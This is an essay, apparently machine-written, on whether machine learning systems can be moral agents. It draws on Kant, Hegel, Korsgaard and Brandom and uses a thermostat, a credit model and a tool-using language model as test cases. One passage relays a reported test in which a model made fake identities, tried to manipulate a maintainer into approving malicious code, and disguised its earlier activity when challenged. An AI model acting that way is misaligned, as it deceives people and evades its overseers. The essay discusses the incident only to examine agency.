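# Whether machine learning systems can be moral agents: intention, deliberation, accountability and the charge of a category mistake

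## Agents, moral agents and machine learning systems

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold accountable for them. The usual example is an adult human. Philosophers have long asked whether a machine could be one too, and the question has become practical now that programs refuse loans, write software and carry out errands on the internet with little supervision. Most of these programs are built with machine learning, in which engineers use a procedure that finds rules in data instead of writing the rules themselves.

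Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent". In computing, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, while in moral philosophy, an agent is someone we can ask to explain her actions. Few people doubt that some programs are agents in the computing sense, but it does not follow that we can sensibly blame them.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The standard definition of an agent in computing comes from Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as a motor or a screen. The agent's behaviour is a function, f: P* → A, that maps every possible history of input (the set P*) to one of the available actions (the set A). Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of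 slides from the same textbook, lists humans, robots and thermostats as examples.

An agent of this kind is rational if it selects whichever action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given its evidence and its built-in knowledge. The designer usually picks the measure, and a badly chosen one can reward the wrong behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it collects can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt out and cleaning again. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own input, so a vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear is more autonomous than one with a fixed route. This engineering sense of "autonomy" differs from Kant's, which means being subject to a law that one gives oneself.

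The notion of an agent is deliberately loose. Russell and Norvig describe it as a tool for analysing systems, and allow that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" on receiving "2 + 2", though this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a stricter definition, because every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Their definition requires that a system act over a period of time, in pursuit of its own agenda (which a designer may have built in), and that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program is not an agent under this definition, because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally come back to it as input. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat does count as an agent, since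 the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures next.

Philosophers also use "agency" in a wide sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that things that enter into causal relations can be said to act on each other, and in that sense agency is nearly everywhere. Usually, though, philosophers mean the capacity for intentional action, an approach they associate above all with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises Anscombe's test: an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that calls for the agent's reasons. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, illustrates the difference between causes and reasons with two examples. John blinked because sand got into his eye, which is a cause, but he drank the milk because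 he feared he was dehydrating and believed that milk would quench his thirst, which is a reason.

Some philosophers think agency doesn't always require beliefs or desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "minimal agency", which they ascribe to simple organisms that have neither. But nobody proposes to hold those organisms to account, and moral agency requires more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the capacity "to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct".

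The classical view breaks this into three conditions:

- Intention: a moral agent does things because of what she aims at and what she believes.
- Deliberation: she weighs the considerations for and against an act, moral ones among them, and settles on what to do.
- Accountability: others may rightly demand that she justify what she did, and may praise or blame her for it.

Brey describes a person who finds a wallet, thinks about what to do with it, judges that handing it to the police is right, forms the intention to do so and does it. If the person keeps the wallet instead, others can reproach him, because they expect him to behave morally and know that he can. On this view, young children, animals and inanimate objects are not moral agents, and neither are adults who cannot tell right from wrong.

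A being that is not a moral agent may still be a moral patient, which is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011) describes moral agents as the sources of moral action and moral patients as its receivers. Most adults are both, and are also agents in the engineering sense, so we need less typical cases to distinguish the three ideas. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent in the engineering sense but, on nearly every view, neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. A man in a deep coma is a moral patient, since a thief who robs him wrongs him, but he does not act on anything and nobody can hold him to account.

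Any moral agent is also an agent in the engineering sense, because the engineering definition is so wide. The usual candidate for a moral agent that is not a moral patient is a corporation, though whether corporations are moral agents is contested. Fourie reports Peter French's argument that a company's internal decision structure turns the intentions of individuals into a decision of the company's own, and Manuel Velasquez's reply that actions always originate in the members. Either way, the company has legal agency, meaning that its actions can create, alter or end rights and duties. Fourie also separates legal agency from moral agency for machines, which leaves room for a legal system to treat a program as a legal agent while the question of its moral agency stays open.

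### How a machine learning system works

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple model might estimate the probability that a borrower will default on a loan. It multiplies each fact about the borrower, recorded as a number, by a parameter, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameters start at arbitrary values, so the first estimates are arbitrary too. Training adjusts the parameters until the estimates fit the records of past loans.

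To do this, the engineers need a loss function, which measures how wrong an estimate is. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is −ln p if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if she repaid, where p is the estimated probability of default. If the model gave a probability of 0.2 and the borrower defaulted, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. An estimate of 0.8 would have given a loss of about 0.22. Averaging the loss over all the past loans gives a single number, L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters.

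Gradient descent is the usual procedure for making that number smaller. It computes, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if the parameter went up a little, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is the size of the step. Suppose the borrower who defaulted had missed a payment the year before, which the model records as a 1. For a model of this type, the slope for one record is (p − y)x, where x is the recorded fact and y is 1 for a default, so the slope here is (0.2 − 1) × 1 = −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter for missed payments rises by 0.08, and the next applicant who has missed a payment will get a slightly higher estimate. Training consists of a very large number of such steps. It is a form of optimisation, which means adjusting a system's parameters so that a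 numerical measure of its performance rises or its error falls.

A large language model has the same ingredients on a much larger scale. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary text supplies the right answers. At each position, the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text, and gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters to reduce the total loss. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, points out that this stage uses what engineers call teacher forcing, in which the model receives the true preceding text at every step, never its own earlier output.

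Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model generates complete answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from human ratings, from another model that predicts such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Keshet writes that sampling (drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities) has no part in training and happens only when people use the finished model. This is true of next-token prediction but not of reinforcement learning, because the answers scored during training are sampled from the model.

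Training sets a model's parameters, and running the model in ordinary use does not change them. A user who corrects a language model in conversation adds to the text it takes in, which may well change its next answer, but a new conversation begins without the correction unless another program has stored it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes a growing role for "learning at inference time", meaning adaptation while the model is running.

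By itself, a language model only produces text. To make it do things, engineers wrap it in more code, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. They define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness sends the model an instruction and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. If the model's output contains a tool command in the agreed format, the harness executes the command, appends the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats without human steering until the output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit. The model does not change between passes, so its progress on the task is kept in the growing text that the harness stores.

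### Three test cases

Claims about "machines" in general are hard to assess because what is true of one machine may be false of another. Three systems can serve as reference points.

The thermostat is the simplest of them. It takes in a temperature reading and puts out a signal that turns the heating on or off. It is not a machine learning system, because an engineer wrote the rule and the householder set the temperature. Only the engineer, in choosing the design, might have optimised anything. A thermostat is an agent by the textbook definition and by Franklin and Graesser's stricter one, yet nobody would blame it for a cold house, so an argument that a more complex machine is a moral agent should not apply equally well to a thermostat.

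The credit-scoring model takes an applicant's record, including income, debts and late payments, and estimates the probability of default. The lender's software compares this estimate with a cut-off and approves or declines the application. Training minimised the error of these estimates on past loans. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists declined credit card applications and refusals of bail among the outputs of automated decision systems, and adds that when such a system uses machine learning, even an expert will typically not know which pattern in the data led to the result. Although the model can do a person far more harm than a thermostat can, it is less of an agent. Like the payroll program, it runs when called and then stops, and its output does not normally affect its later input. One could object that its output does affect its later input if the lender retrains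 it on its own past decisions, since rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

The tool-using language model receives an instruction and, as it works, the results of its tool calls. It outputs text, and the surrounding software (the harness) runs part of that text as commands. Training first optimised the model's accuracy at predicting the next token, then its reward.

According to a report that Fourie relays, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous capabilities, ran cyber-security tests on Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. To reach its goal in the test, the system researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and attempted to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal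 evidence, which seems right for a single incident at second hand. The incident is very hard to describe without words for intentional action, such as "attempted" and "fake". Much of the philosophers' disagreement is about whether these words are literally true of the system or only a convenient way of talking about a long series of tool calls.

### Three possible verdicts

Some writers hold that some machines are already moral agents. Brey traces this view, for autonomous robots and software, to Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser in 2000 and to an influential 2004 article by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. Bruno Latour had gone further in 1992 and included speed bumps, arguing that they enforce a moral rule about driving much as a police officer does. These writers mostly revise the concept of a moral agent, and how far one agrees with them depends on the revision. For example,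 a machine can qualify more easily if moral agents are defined simply as the sources of moral action, because that definition leaves out accountability.

Another view is that present systems are not moral agents but a machine could be. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) denies agency to systems that work by optimisation and sets out what an architecture would need to respond to norms, including boundaries that the system does not trade off against other goods and an alarm that can suspend its processing. Keshet likewise concludes that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. His argument rests on the workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, so it does not by itself rule out moral responsibility in a machine of another design.

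The remaining position is that the question misapplies the word "agent". On this view, calling a credit-scoring model a moral agent is more like giving a number a colour than making a false claim that a better model might one day make true. Two recent works come close to saying this. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds "definitional anthropomorphism" in official documents, including a European Commission report that defines agentic AI as having "reasoning" and making judgement calls. It objects that such terms attribute human faculties to systems that operate on different principles. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that presenting AI systems as independent agents mischaracterises them, because people outside the system set its purposes. But it limits part of its argument to the time before artificial general intelligence, which would be unnecessary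 if the word could never apply to a machine.

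## Kant on the will, maxims and imputation

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), made intention, deliberation and accountability parts of a single theory of the will. He writes that everything in nature works in accordance with laws, but only a rational being can act on its representation of a law, meaning its own idea of one (4:412, cited by volume and page of the Academy edition, the standard German text). He calls this capacity a will.

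A stone falls according to the law of gravity but has no idea of that law. A thermostat that switches on the heating at 19 degrees has no idea of its rule either, since that idea was in the minds of the engineer and the householder. Suppose a mother resolves to keep her baby's room above 19 degrees, checks the thermometer at night and turns on the heating herself. The room warms up just as it would with the thermostat, but she acts because she has the rule in mind and accepts it, and she could also question whether it is a good rule.

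Kant never limits this capacity to human beings. At 4:389 he says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only humans. *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) calls his ethics "anthropocentric" in the course of rejecting Kantian machines, but that description fits such passages badly. Kant's description of the will at 4:446, as a kind of causality that belongs to living beings so far as they are rational, does look like a restriction, but "living" here need not mean biological. *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) defines life as the capacity to act on one's representations (6:211).

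Human beings often fail to do what reason recommends, so the moral law takes the form of an imperative for them, expressed with an "ought". Kant explains at 4:414 that a perfectly good will would need no imperatives, because it would already want what the law requires. Many imperatives are hypothetical, meaning that they apply only to someone with a certain aim. At 4:415 he remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as instructions, since each serves its purpose perfectly. A categorical imperative applies whatever one's aims are, and Kant thinks that only this type can express a moral duty.

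In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant separates "humanity", the capacity to set ends and organise the means to them, from "personality", the capacity to give oneself moral laws and be accountable for following them. In a note (6:26), he allows that a being might reason expertly about how to get the greatest sum of what it wants without ever suspecting that a moral law exists.

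### From an incentive to an act

An act begins with an incentive, which is whatever draws a person towards it, such as a desire, a fear or respect for the moral law. Kant claims in the *Religion* (6:23–24) that an incentive can bring a person to act only if she has first taken it up into her maxim. A maxim is the principle on which she acts, of the form "I will do A in circumstances C for end E". Henry Allison gave this claim about incentives its usual name, the incorporation thesis (Favaretto 2023, *O que é Incorporar um Motivo a uma Máxima?*). On this view, a hungry person eats because she treats her hunger as a good enough reason to eat, not because hunger makes her eat in the way that a push makes a ball roll.

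Kant's example of the lying promise, at 4:422, shows how a person moves from an incentive to a maxim. A man needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay a loan. His incentive is the wish to get out of trouble, which he could have without acting on it. If he decides to act on it, his maxim is roughly this: when I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, though I know I never will, in order to get out of trouble. The maxim is general even if he means to lie only once, because he treats a shortage of money as a sufficient reason for a false promise. Kant calls a maxim a subjective principle because the person actually acts on it, and he contrasts it with the law, on which every rational being ought to act.

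The man can test his maxim against the categorical imperative, which requires him to act only on a maxim that he can at the same time will to be a universal law (4:421). He imagines a world in which, as a law of nature, everyone who is short of money makes false promises to repay. Nobody in that world would believe such a promise, so it would not get anyone a loan. In willing his maxim as a universal law, he would be willing both a way of getting money and a world in which it could not work.

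The false promiser's maxim fails this test because it works only as long as most other people do not act on it. The failure does not depend on the consequences of his own lie, which he may well get away with and which lending would survive. At 4:402, Kant separates the question whether a false promise is prudent from the question whether it is right. At 4:429–430, he reaches the same verdict from the imperative to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. The lender cannot share the borrower's purpose, because he would refuse the loan if he knew about it.

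Other maxims fail the test in a different way. A prosperous man resolves never to help anyone in need. Kant accepts, at 4:423, that the human race could survive if everyone lived like that. But the man cannot consistently will such a world, since he may one day need help and would have deprived himself of any hope of it.

The last step is the choice itself, because the borrower can still act on his maxim after learning that it fails. If he does, he isn't trying to make lying a universal law. Wrongdoers usually want the rule to hold for everyone else and make an exception for themselves, as Kant observes (4:424). If the borrower drops the maxim, his reason matters. He may fear getting caught, or he may refuse because a false promise is wrong, but in either case an onlooker would see only a man who did not ask for a loan. Kant's merchant, whom Manna and Nath also discuss, charges children the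 same fair price as everyone else because it is good for business, so he does what duty requires but not from duty.

It follows that good behaviour never proves a moral motive. Kant admits at 4:407 that even with the strictest self-examination, nobody can rule out hidden self-love as the motive for a dutiful act. A sceptic may therefore say that we cannot infer a machine's maxims with certainty from its good record, but must then say the same about humans.

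The incorporation thesis rests heavily on one sentence, and not everyone reads it as Allison does. McCarty (2020), in *Kant's Incorporation Requirement*, calls the sentence obscure but acknowledges how much recent interpreters rely on it. He has also denied that it states Allison's thesis, since Kant wrote it while defending the view that a person is either good or evil, with nothing in between. If so, the sentence may concern a person's basic moral outlook more than her individual actions. The dispute has little effect on the example of the lying promise, because eight years before he wrote the *Religion*, Kant had already described the borrower as resolving on a maxim.

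### The will as lawgiver and the power of choice

Kant had two German words for what English calls "will", although he did not keep them apart consistently in the *Groundwork*. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:213 and 6:226), *Wille* is practical reason as the source of the moral law, and *Willkür* is the power of choice, with which a person adopts maxims and acts on them. The borrower recognises through his *Wille* that his maxim could not be a law for everyone, and chooses through his *Willkür* whether to act on it. Kant adds that, strictly speaking, only *Willkür* is free, because *Wille* gives laws for maxims and does not deal directly with acts.

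The distinction helps answer an old objection to Kant's claim that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same" (4:447). Henry Sidgwick complained in 1888 that if people are free only when they act morally, then wrongdoers are not free and nobody can blame them. But a person can be under a law without obeying it, as a speeding driver is still under the speed limit. The liar's own reason gives him the law, and he freely chooses a maxim that breaks it. Allison's reading of the incorporation thesis supports this answer, since it holds that a person who acts on a desire has made it her reason for acting.

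Heteronomy is the opposite of autonomy in Kant's sense. A will is heteronomous when its rule depends on something else the person wants, so that I ought to do one thing because I will another (4:444). A borrower who keeps his promises only to protect his credit follows a heteronomous principle, but he still chose to follow it and can be held responsible for that choice.

In a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* that Manna and Nath quote, Kant says that sensory impulses affect both humans and animals. These impulses determine what an animal does, but a human being can determine herself independently of them. Kant therefore calls the animal's power of choice brute and the human's free.

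### Acting under the idea of freedom

The claim that people choose freely sounds like a claim about causes that nobody could prove. Kant tries to avoid this difficulty at 4:448 by arguing that a being that cannot act except under the idea of its own freedom is free for practical purposes. Every law that would bind a free being therefore binds this one too, whether or not a theory could show that it is free.

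Kant bases this on what it takes to make a judgement. Suppose that while the borrower is working out whether a false promise is permissible, someone tells him that a pill has already fixed what he will conclude. He might believe this, but he cannot use it to reach his conclusion. If he said "it is permissible, because I took the pill", he would be reporting the pill's effect on him rather than judging whether the promise is permissible. In Kant's terms, a person who knowingly took her judgements from elsewhere would be attributing them to an impulse and not to her reason. Similarly, someone deliberating about what to do has to regard herself as the author of the principles on which she acts.

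Kant explains in a footnote that he takes this approach to avoid having to prove freedom in theory. This approach suffices for practical purposes because the question "What ought I to do?" comes up only for someone who is deliberating, and she cannot answer it by waiting to see what prior causes make her do. Even if she had proof that all her acts have prior causes, she would still have to decide what to do.

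The argument is less useful for judging whether another being is free, because it concerns how deliberating beings must regard themselves. Kant extends it to others by claiming that we must ascribe the idea of freedom to every rational being that has a will. We therefore have to know already that a being has a will before we can apply the argument to it, and treating a thermostat as free would not make it free.

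At 4:450 Kant admits that he seems to have argued in a circle, calling people free because they are subject to the moral law, and subject to the moral law because they are free. He answers at 4:452 that a rational being can consider itself from two standpoints. As part of the world of the senses, a person finds that her acts follow natural laws like everything else. As an intelligence, she regards herself as subject to laws that come from reason alone. Kant insists at 4:446 that a free will must follow laws of its own kind, so neither a random event nor an event that someone else caused would be an exercise of free will. At 4:459 he concedes that nobody can explain how freedom is possible, and that philosophers can only defend it against those who declare it impossible.

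### Persons and things

Kant explains accountability through imputation, which he defines in *The Metaphysics of Morals* as the judgement that someone is the author, or free cause, of an act (6:227). He also uses imputation to distinguish persons from things. A person is a being to whom acts can be imputed, and a thing is something to which nothing can be imputed (6:223). In the *Groundwork*, he had distinguished them by worth instead, writing that beings without reason have value only as means and are called things, while persons are ends in themselves (4:428).

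Either way, Kant's distinction between persons and things does not depend on how well they behave. A court can acquit a man only because he is the kind of being that could be guilty. A thermostat that fails on a freezing night is neither guilty nor innocent, and a more reliable one would deserve no moral credit. If the credit-scoring model is a thing in this sense, its unfair refusals are not wrongs it has committed, and making it more accurate would not change that.

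We cannot tell from the definition at 6:223 alone which beings are persons and which are things. That depends on whether a being has the capacities Kant describes, and the wording does not rule out that someone might one day build a person. The division is also rather coarse. Animals count as things, and a man in a deep coma is hard to place. Kant's scheme leaves little room for moral patients who are not moral agents, and many present-day philosophers would reject it for that reason alone.

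### The turnspit and the thinking automaton

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argued that an act is not free merely because its source is inside the agent. People often use that standard, by which someone who lies down because she is tired acts freely and someone whom the wind knocks over does not. Kant illustrates why it is not enough with a series of machines (5:96–101), including a clock, whose motion people also call free because it moves its hands without anyone pushing them.

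Kant argues that if a person's act follows from thoughts and desires that occur in time, these have earlier causes, which have earlier causes in turn. The past is no longer in her power when she acts, so if her act follows necessarily from the past, it is not in her power either, even if some of the causes were thoughts rather than movements of matter. Leibniz had called a being driven by ideas in this way a spiritual automaton, as opposed to a material one. If human freedom amounted to no more than that, Kant writes at 5:97, it would be "nothing better than the freedom of a turnspit", a device that keeps a roast turning by itself once wound up.

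For Kant, finding beliefs and desires inside a machine would not be enough to establish that it is a moral agent. Even if the tool-using language model had real beliefs that caused its tool calls, he would count it as a spiritual automaton unless there was something more to it. He would say the same of a human being if there were nothing more to her than a sequence of events in time.

Kant argues at 5:99 that if we knew every motive a man had and every outside influence on him, we could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse of the sun or moon, and he would still be free. For Kant, the man's acts have natural causes only as they appear to us. As he is in himself, outside time, he is the author of his whole character. So predictability is not what makes a turnspit unfree. Kant draws some support from ordinary moral experience. A man may explain a past lie as the natural result of bad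 habits, but he still reproaches himself if he knows that he was in his senses when he told it. People even reproach children who seem to be born villains, and the children accept the reproach. These examples are good evidence of how people judge one another, but weaker evidence that the judgements are correct.

The last machine is an automaton by Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor who became famous in the 1730s for a mechanical flute player and a duck that appeared to digest its food. Kant mentions him at 5:101 while addressing a problem about God. If God created human beings, and their acts belong to them in time as they really are, then God is the ultimate cause of everything they do. A man would be a puppet, or one of Vaucanson's automata, which the supreme craftsman had built and wound up. Self-consciousness would make him a thinking automaton, but his sense of acting spontaneously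 would be a delusion, since a being can be fully aware of its own states without being their source. However many of the causes lay inside him, the first of them would be "in a foreign hand".

Kant's solution is that God creates beings as they are in themselves, while their acts belong to the world of appearances, so God does not cause the acts. He admits that this is hard to understand. On this view, having a maker does not by itself make a being unfree, since Kant thinks people have a maker too. A being is unfree if its acts trace back through an unbroken series of causes to its maker and it is nothing more than that series. A language model's outputs trace back to its training in this way, and a person's acts, as they appear in time, trace back to her upbringing. Kant gives no method for finding out whether either of them is anything more than such a series.

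### How much metaphysics the account needs

Some scholars take the free cause outside time literally. On this reading, each imputable act has both natural causes and a free cause that no natural law governs, and it is notoriously hard to understand how one act could result from both. The text supports this reading, since Kant states at 5:97 that without transcendental freedom, which he defines as independence from everything empirical, neither moral law nor imputation is possible.

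Others, such as Christine Korsgaard, hold that Kant is describing two standpoints on a single act, not a second cause of it. An observer explains the act by its causes, while the person who performs it decides on it for reasons. They can point to 4:458, where Kant describes the world of understanding as only a standpoint that reason must take to think of itself as practical. *Acting under the idea of freedom* goes further, arguing that in practice we don't need transcendental freedom to impute immoral acts to one another, though it agrees with Kant that people cannot give up thinking of themselves as free.

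The literal view seems more faithful to the passages on automata. The thinking automaton already regards itself as free, and Kant objects that it is wrong. If regarding oneself as free were enough, he would have had no reason to mention Vaucanson's automata. But the literal view helps little in deciding whom we may hold accountable, because nobody can inspect a cause outside time in a person any more than in a machine. The two-standpoint view at least ties accountability to whether a being deliberates, which we can find evidence of in ordinary life.

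A related dispute concerns what a mind could be made of. Tobias Schlicht, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports Andrew Brook's view that Kant was close to being a functionalist. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, so the same state could exist in a brain or in a computer. Brook relies on Kant's refusal to say what the mind really is. Allison replies that thinking, for Kant, is more than elaborate information processing, because the thinker must be conscious of herself as thinking. Even if Brook is right, he has shown only that Kant leaves room for a thinking machine, such as the thinking automaton.

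A being to which others could impute acts would have to meet these conditions:

1. It acts on its own idea of a rule, and does not merely behave as the rule describes.
2. It has incentives, but none of them leads to an act until the being has adopted it into a maxim.
3. It can ask whether its maxim could be a law for everyone, and the answer can move it to act even when none of its other ends would benefit.
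4. When it judges and decides, it has to regard itself as the author of its judgements and principles.
5. It really is the source of its acts, so that their causes do not all lead back to a foreign hand. Scholars who see only two standpoints on one act would drop this condition or fold it into the requirement that the being regard itself as an author.

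## Agency as commitment and self-constitution after Kant

The hardest of Kant's conditions to apply is that a being must really be the source of its acts. Later philosophers in his tradition kept the idea that a person is the author of their acts, but based authorship on things that are easier to identify. Hegel, in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), bases it on what the person knew and willed. Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), bases it on the principles that make the person a single agent, and Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), bases it on the commitments other people can hold the person to.

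### Hegel on deed and action

Whatever a person does changes something, and the change usually has more causes and effects than anyone could list. Hegel remarks that we could call almost any contributing factor in an event like the French Revolution responsible for it (§115). In this weak sense, being responsible only means having had a part in what happened. Hegel distinguishes a person's deed (*Tat*), which is everything she brings about, from her action (*Handlung*), which is the part of the deed she knew about and willed. We may impute only the action to her, a principle Hegel calls "the right to know" (§117).

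Hegel's example is Oedipus, who killed a stranger on the road and learned years later that the man was his father. The deed was the killing of his father, but the action was the killing of a stranger. So nobody can accuse Oedipus of parricide, in his view, although Oedipus knowingly killed a man. The heroes of Greek tragedy did not draw this distinction and accepted responsibility for the whole deed (§118).

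Most interpreters take a deed to be only what a person causes, and conclude that Oedipus was wrong to take the blame for parricide and incest. Han-Pile (2025), in *'I suffered my deeds more than I acted them'*, disputes this and argues that the tragic deed also has an intentional structure. If she is right, a program that merely causes harm may not have deeds in the sense that interested Hegel in the tragedies.

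Hegel holds at §119 that a thinking person's purpose includes the general character of her act, which he calls the intention. Otherwise, people could abuse the right to know by describing their acts as narrowly as possible. An arsonist could say that he had only set light to one small piece of wood, although an adult who lights a fire knows that fire spreads. Nor can a murderer claim to have injured only a piece of flesh, because he attacked a life. Young children and people with severe mental illness may not grasp the general character of their acts, so Hegel holds them responsible for little or nothing (§120).

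His view of bad luck is less clear. At §118 he allows a person to disown every consequence except the first, since she intended only that one. But at §119 he adds that if a fire spreads further than intended, the bad luck still counts against the arsonist, and he quotes the proverb "A flung stone is the devil's." One way to reconcile the two passages is to say that people answer for the risks of the kind of act they knew they were doing, even if they did not foresee the particular outcome.

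This account does not require a free cause behind the act. Kant thought that a person's real motive might always be hidden, even from herself. Hegel writes in §124 of the Philosophy of Right that "what the subject is, is the series of his actions", and he mocks historians who explain away every great achievement as vanity. On his view, other people can investigate authorship by asking what a person knew and what kind of act she took herself to be doing.

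Suppose someone tells a tool-using language model to free up disk space, and it deletes the only copy of her photographs. The loss is part of what the system brought about, but to show that the system also acted, we would have to show that it knew what the files were. Its log might contain the line "these appear to be duplicates". That would be good evidence of an honest mistake if a human assistant had written it, but in a model's log it is evidence only if the text expresses something the system knows.

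If a machine did not act, its owner may still be accountable. At §116 Hegel does not call damage caused by a person's property her own doing, but he holds that it is chargeable to her to some extent because the property is hers. He also notes that some things are harder to control than others.

### Korsgaard on what makes an agent one

In *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, Korsgaard (2014) contrasts a naturalistic conception of agency, on which someone acts whenever the right mental states cause her movements, with a normative one, on which a person makes herself an agent by following certain principles. The naturalistic conception has trouble with a man overcome by a craving for a drink. The craving is his and it causes his arm to move, but he may feel that he was a bystander.

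In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard takes up Plato's comparison of a soul with a city. If a few Spartans raid an Athenian farm on their own initiative, Sparta has not attacked Athens. If the same men march because Sparta decided on it through its constitution, then it has. A person needs a constitution too, in the sense of an order among her motives that settles what counts as her decision. The argument goes roughly like this:

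1. An action is a movement that we can attribute to an agent as a whole, and not merely to some part of her or to a force working on her.
2. We can do this only if something unifies the agent, so that there is a whole for the movement to come from.
3. Desires alone cannot unify a self-conscious being, because she is aware of them and can ask whether to act on them.
4. She has to answer by adopting a principle, and the principle must cover more than the present case. If she willed each act for that occasion only, nothing would distinguish her from whichever desire was moving her at the time.
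5. The hypothetical imperative, which requires her to take the means to her ends, makes her effective. The categorical imperative makes her autonomous, so that what she brings about is her own doing.
6. Both principles therefore apply to anyone who acts, because to act is to unify oneself by means of them.

Korsgaard calls a standard of this kind constitutive. A house that lets in the rain is bad by the standard of what a house is, even if its builder has no interest in keeping people dry. Human beings cannot escape the standards for action by refusing to act, because deciding to do nothing is also an action.

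This view has difficulty explaining bad action. If following the categorical imperative is part of acting, a liar seems not to have acted, and then nobody can blame him. Korsgaard replies that unity comes in degrees, so a bad act is a defective action rather than no action. She describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam but goes for a walk to clear his head. He passes a bookshop, meets a friend there and goes for a drink, then goes home because the noise in the bar gives him a headache. Jeremy has a reason for every step, but he gets nothing done because whatever happens next determines what he does.

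*Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* divides Korsgaard's task into showing that principles of practical reason are constitutive of agency, that they entail moral principles, and that wrongdoing is still possible. It finds her notion of a unified agent problematic throughout. The step from agency to morality looks especially weak. A gangster can be disciplined, consistent and loyal to his principles, and it isn't obvious why being a unified agent should require him to care about his victims. Korsgaard further argues for this step by claiming that reasons are by nature shareable between people, but a reader could reject that argument and still accept everything she writes about unity.

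Kant counted animals as things, while Korsgaard thinks they act. Kohler (2021) explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals* that, on her view, an animal's instincts serve as its principles. Thompson illustrates this with a giraffe in *Body as unity of action*. When the giraffe stretches its neck to reach a leaf, it acts, because the movement comes from its form, meaning the organisation that makes it a giraffe. If a movement of its body does not come from that form, the giraffe has done nothing.

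But a giraffe cannot ask whether it ought to follow its instincts. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, calls the missing capacity "normative self-government", the ability to do something because one thinks one ought to. She believes that non-rational animals lack it, however kindly they may behave. Thompson summarizes her view as holding that each human being has their own form, which includes their history and values.

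Within the Kantian tradition, therefore, something can be an agent without being a moral agent. A machine might act as a giraffe does, without being answerable for anything, so evidence that a language model pursues goals would not show that it is a moral agent.

Our three systems probably don't reach even the giraffe's level. The giraffe maintains itself as the organism it is by eating leaves. A thermostat that switches on the heating does nothing to maintain itself as a thermostat. A language model's outputs don't maintain it either, except indirectly, because developers keep the models that perform well.

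Tool-using language models have some of Jeremy's trouble. A model can see an error message in the result of one tool call, search for the cause, find an outdated file, try to update it, and end the run without having started the original task. Better models do this less. On Korsgaard's view, though, staying on task shows at most that a system is effective. To be an agent, the system would also have to be able to ask whether the task was worth doing and settle the question on a principle of its own.

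### Brandom's parrot

Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as any human observer, but it does not know that anything is red. He points out that reliable responses are everywhere, since a piece of iron sorts environments into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. He calls thermostats and land mines "merely irritable devices".

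The parrot has no grasp of what follows from "That's red." A woman who calls a ball red commits herself to its having a colour and rules out its being green all over, and she can name things that would count as evidence for or against her claim. The credit-scoring model is in much the same position as the parrot. It outputs 0.8, and it is the lender's staff who conclude that the applicant is a bad risk, that a loan to her should cost more, or that someone ought to check her file again.

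Brandom (2018) treats making a claim as taking on a responsibility. The speaker commits herself to something, and other people may always ask what entitles her to it. Understanding an utterance means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. Speakers keep track of all this for one another, which Brandom calls keeping score.

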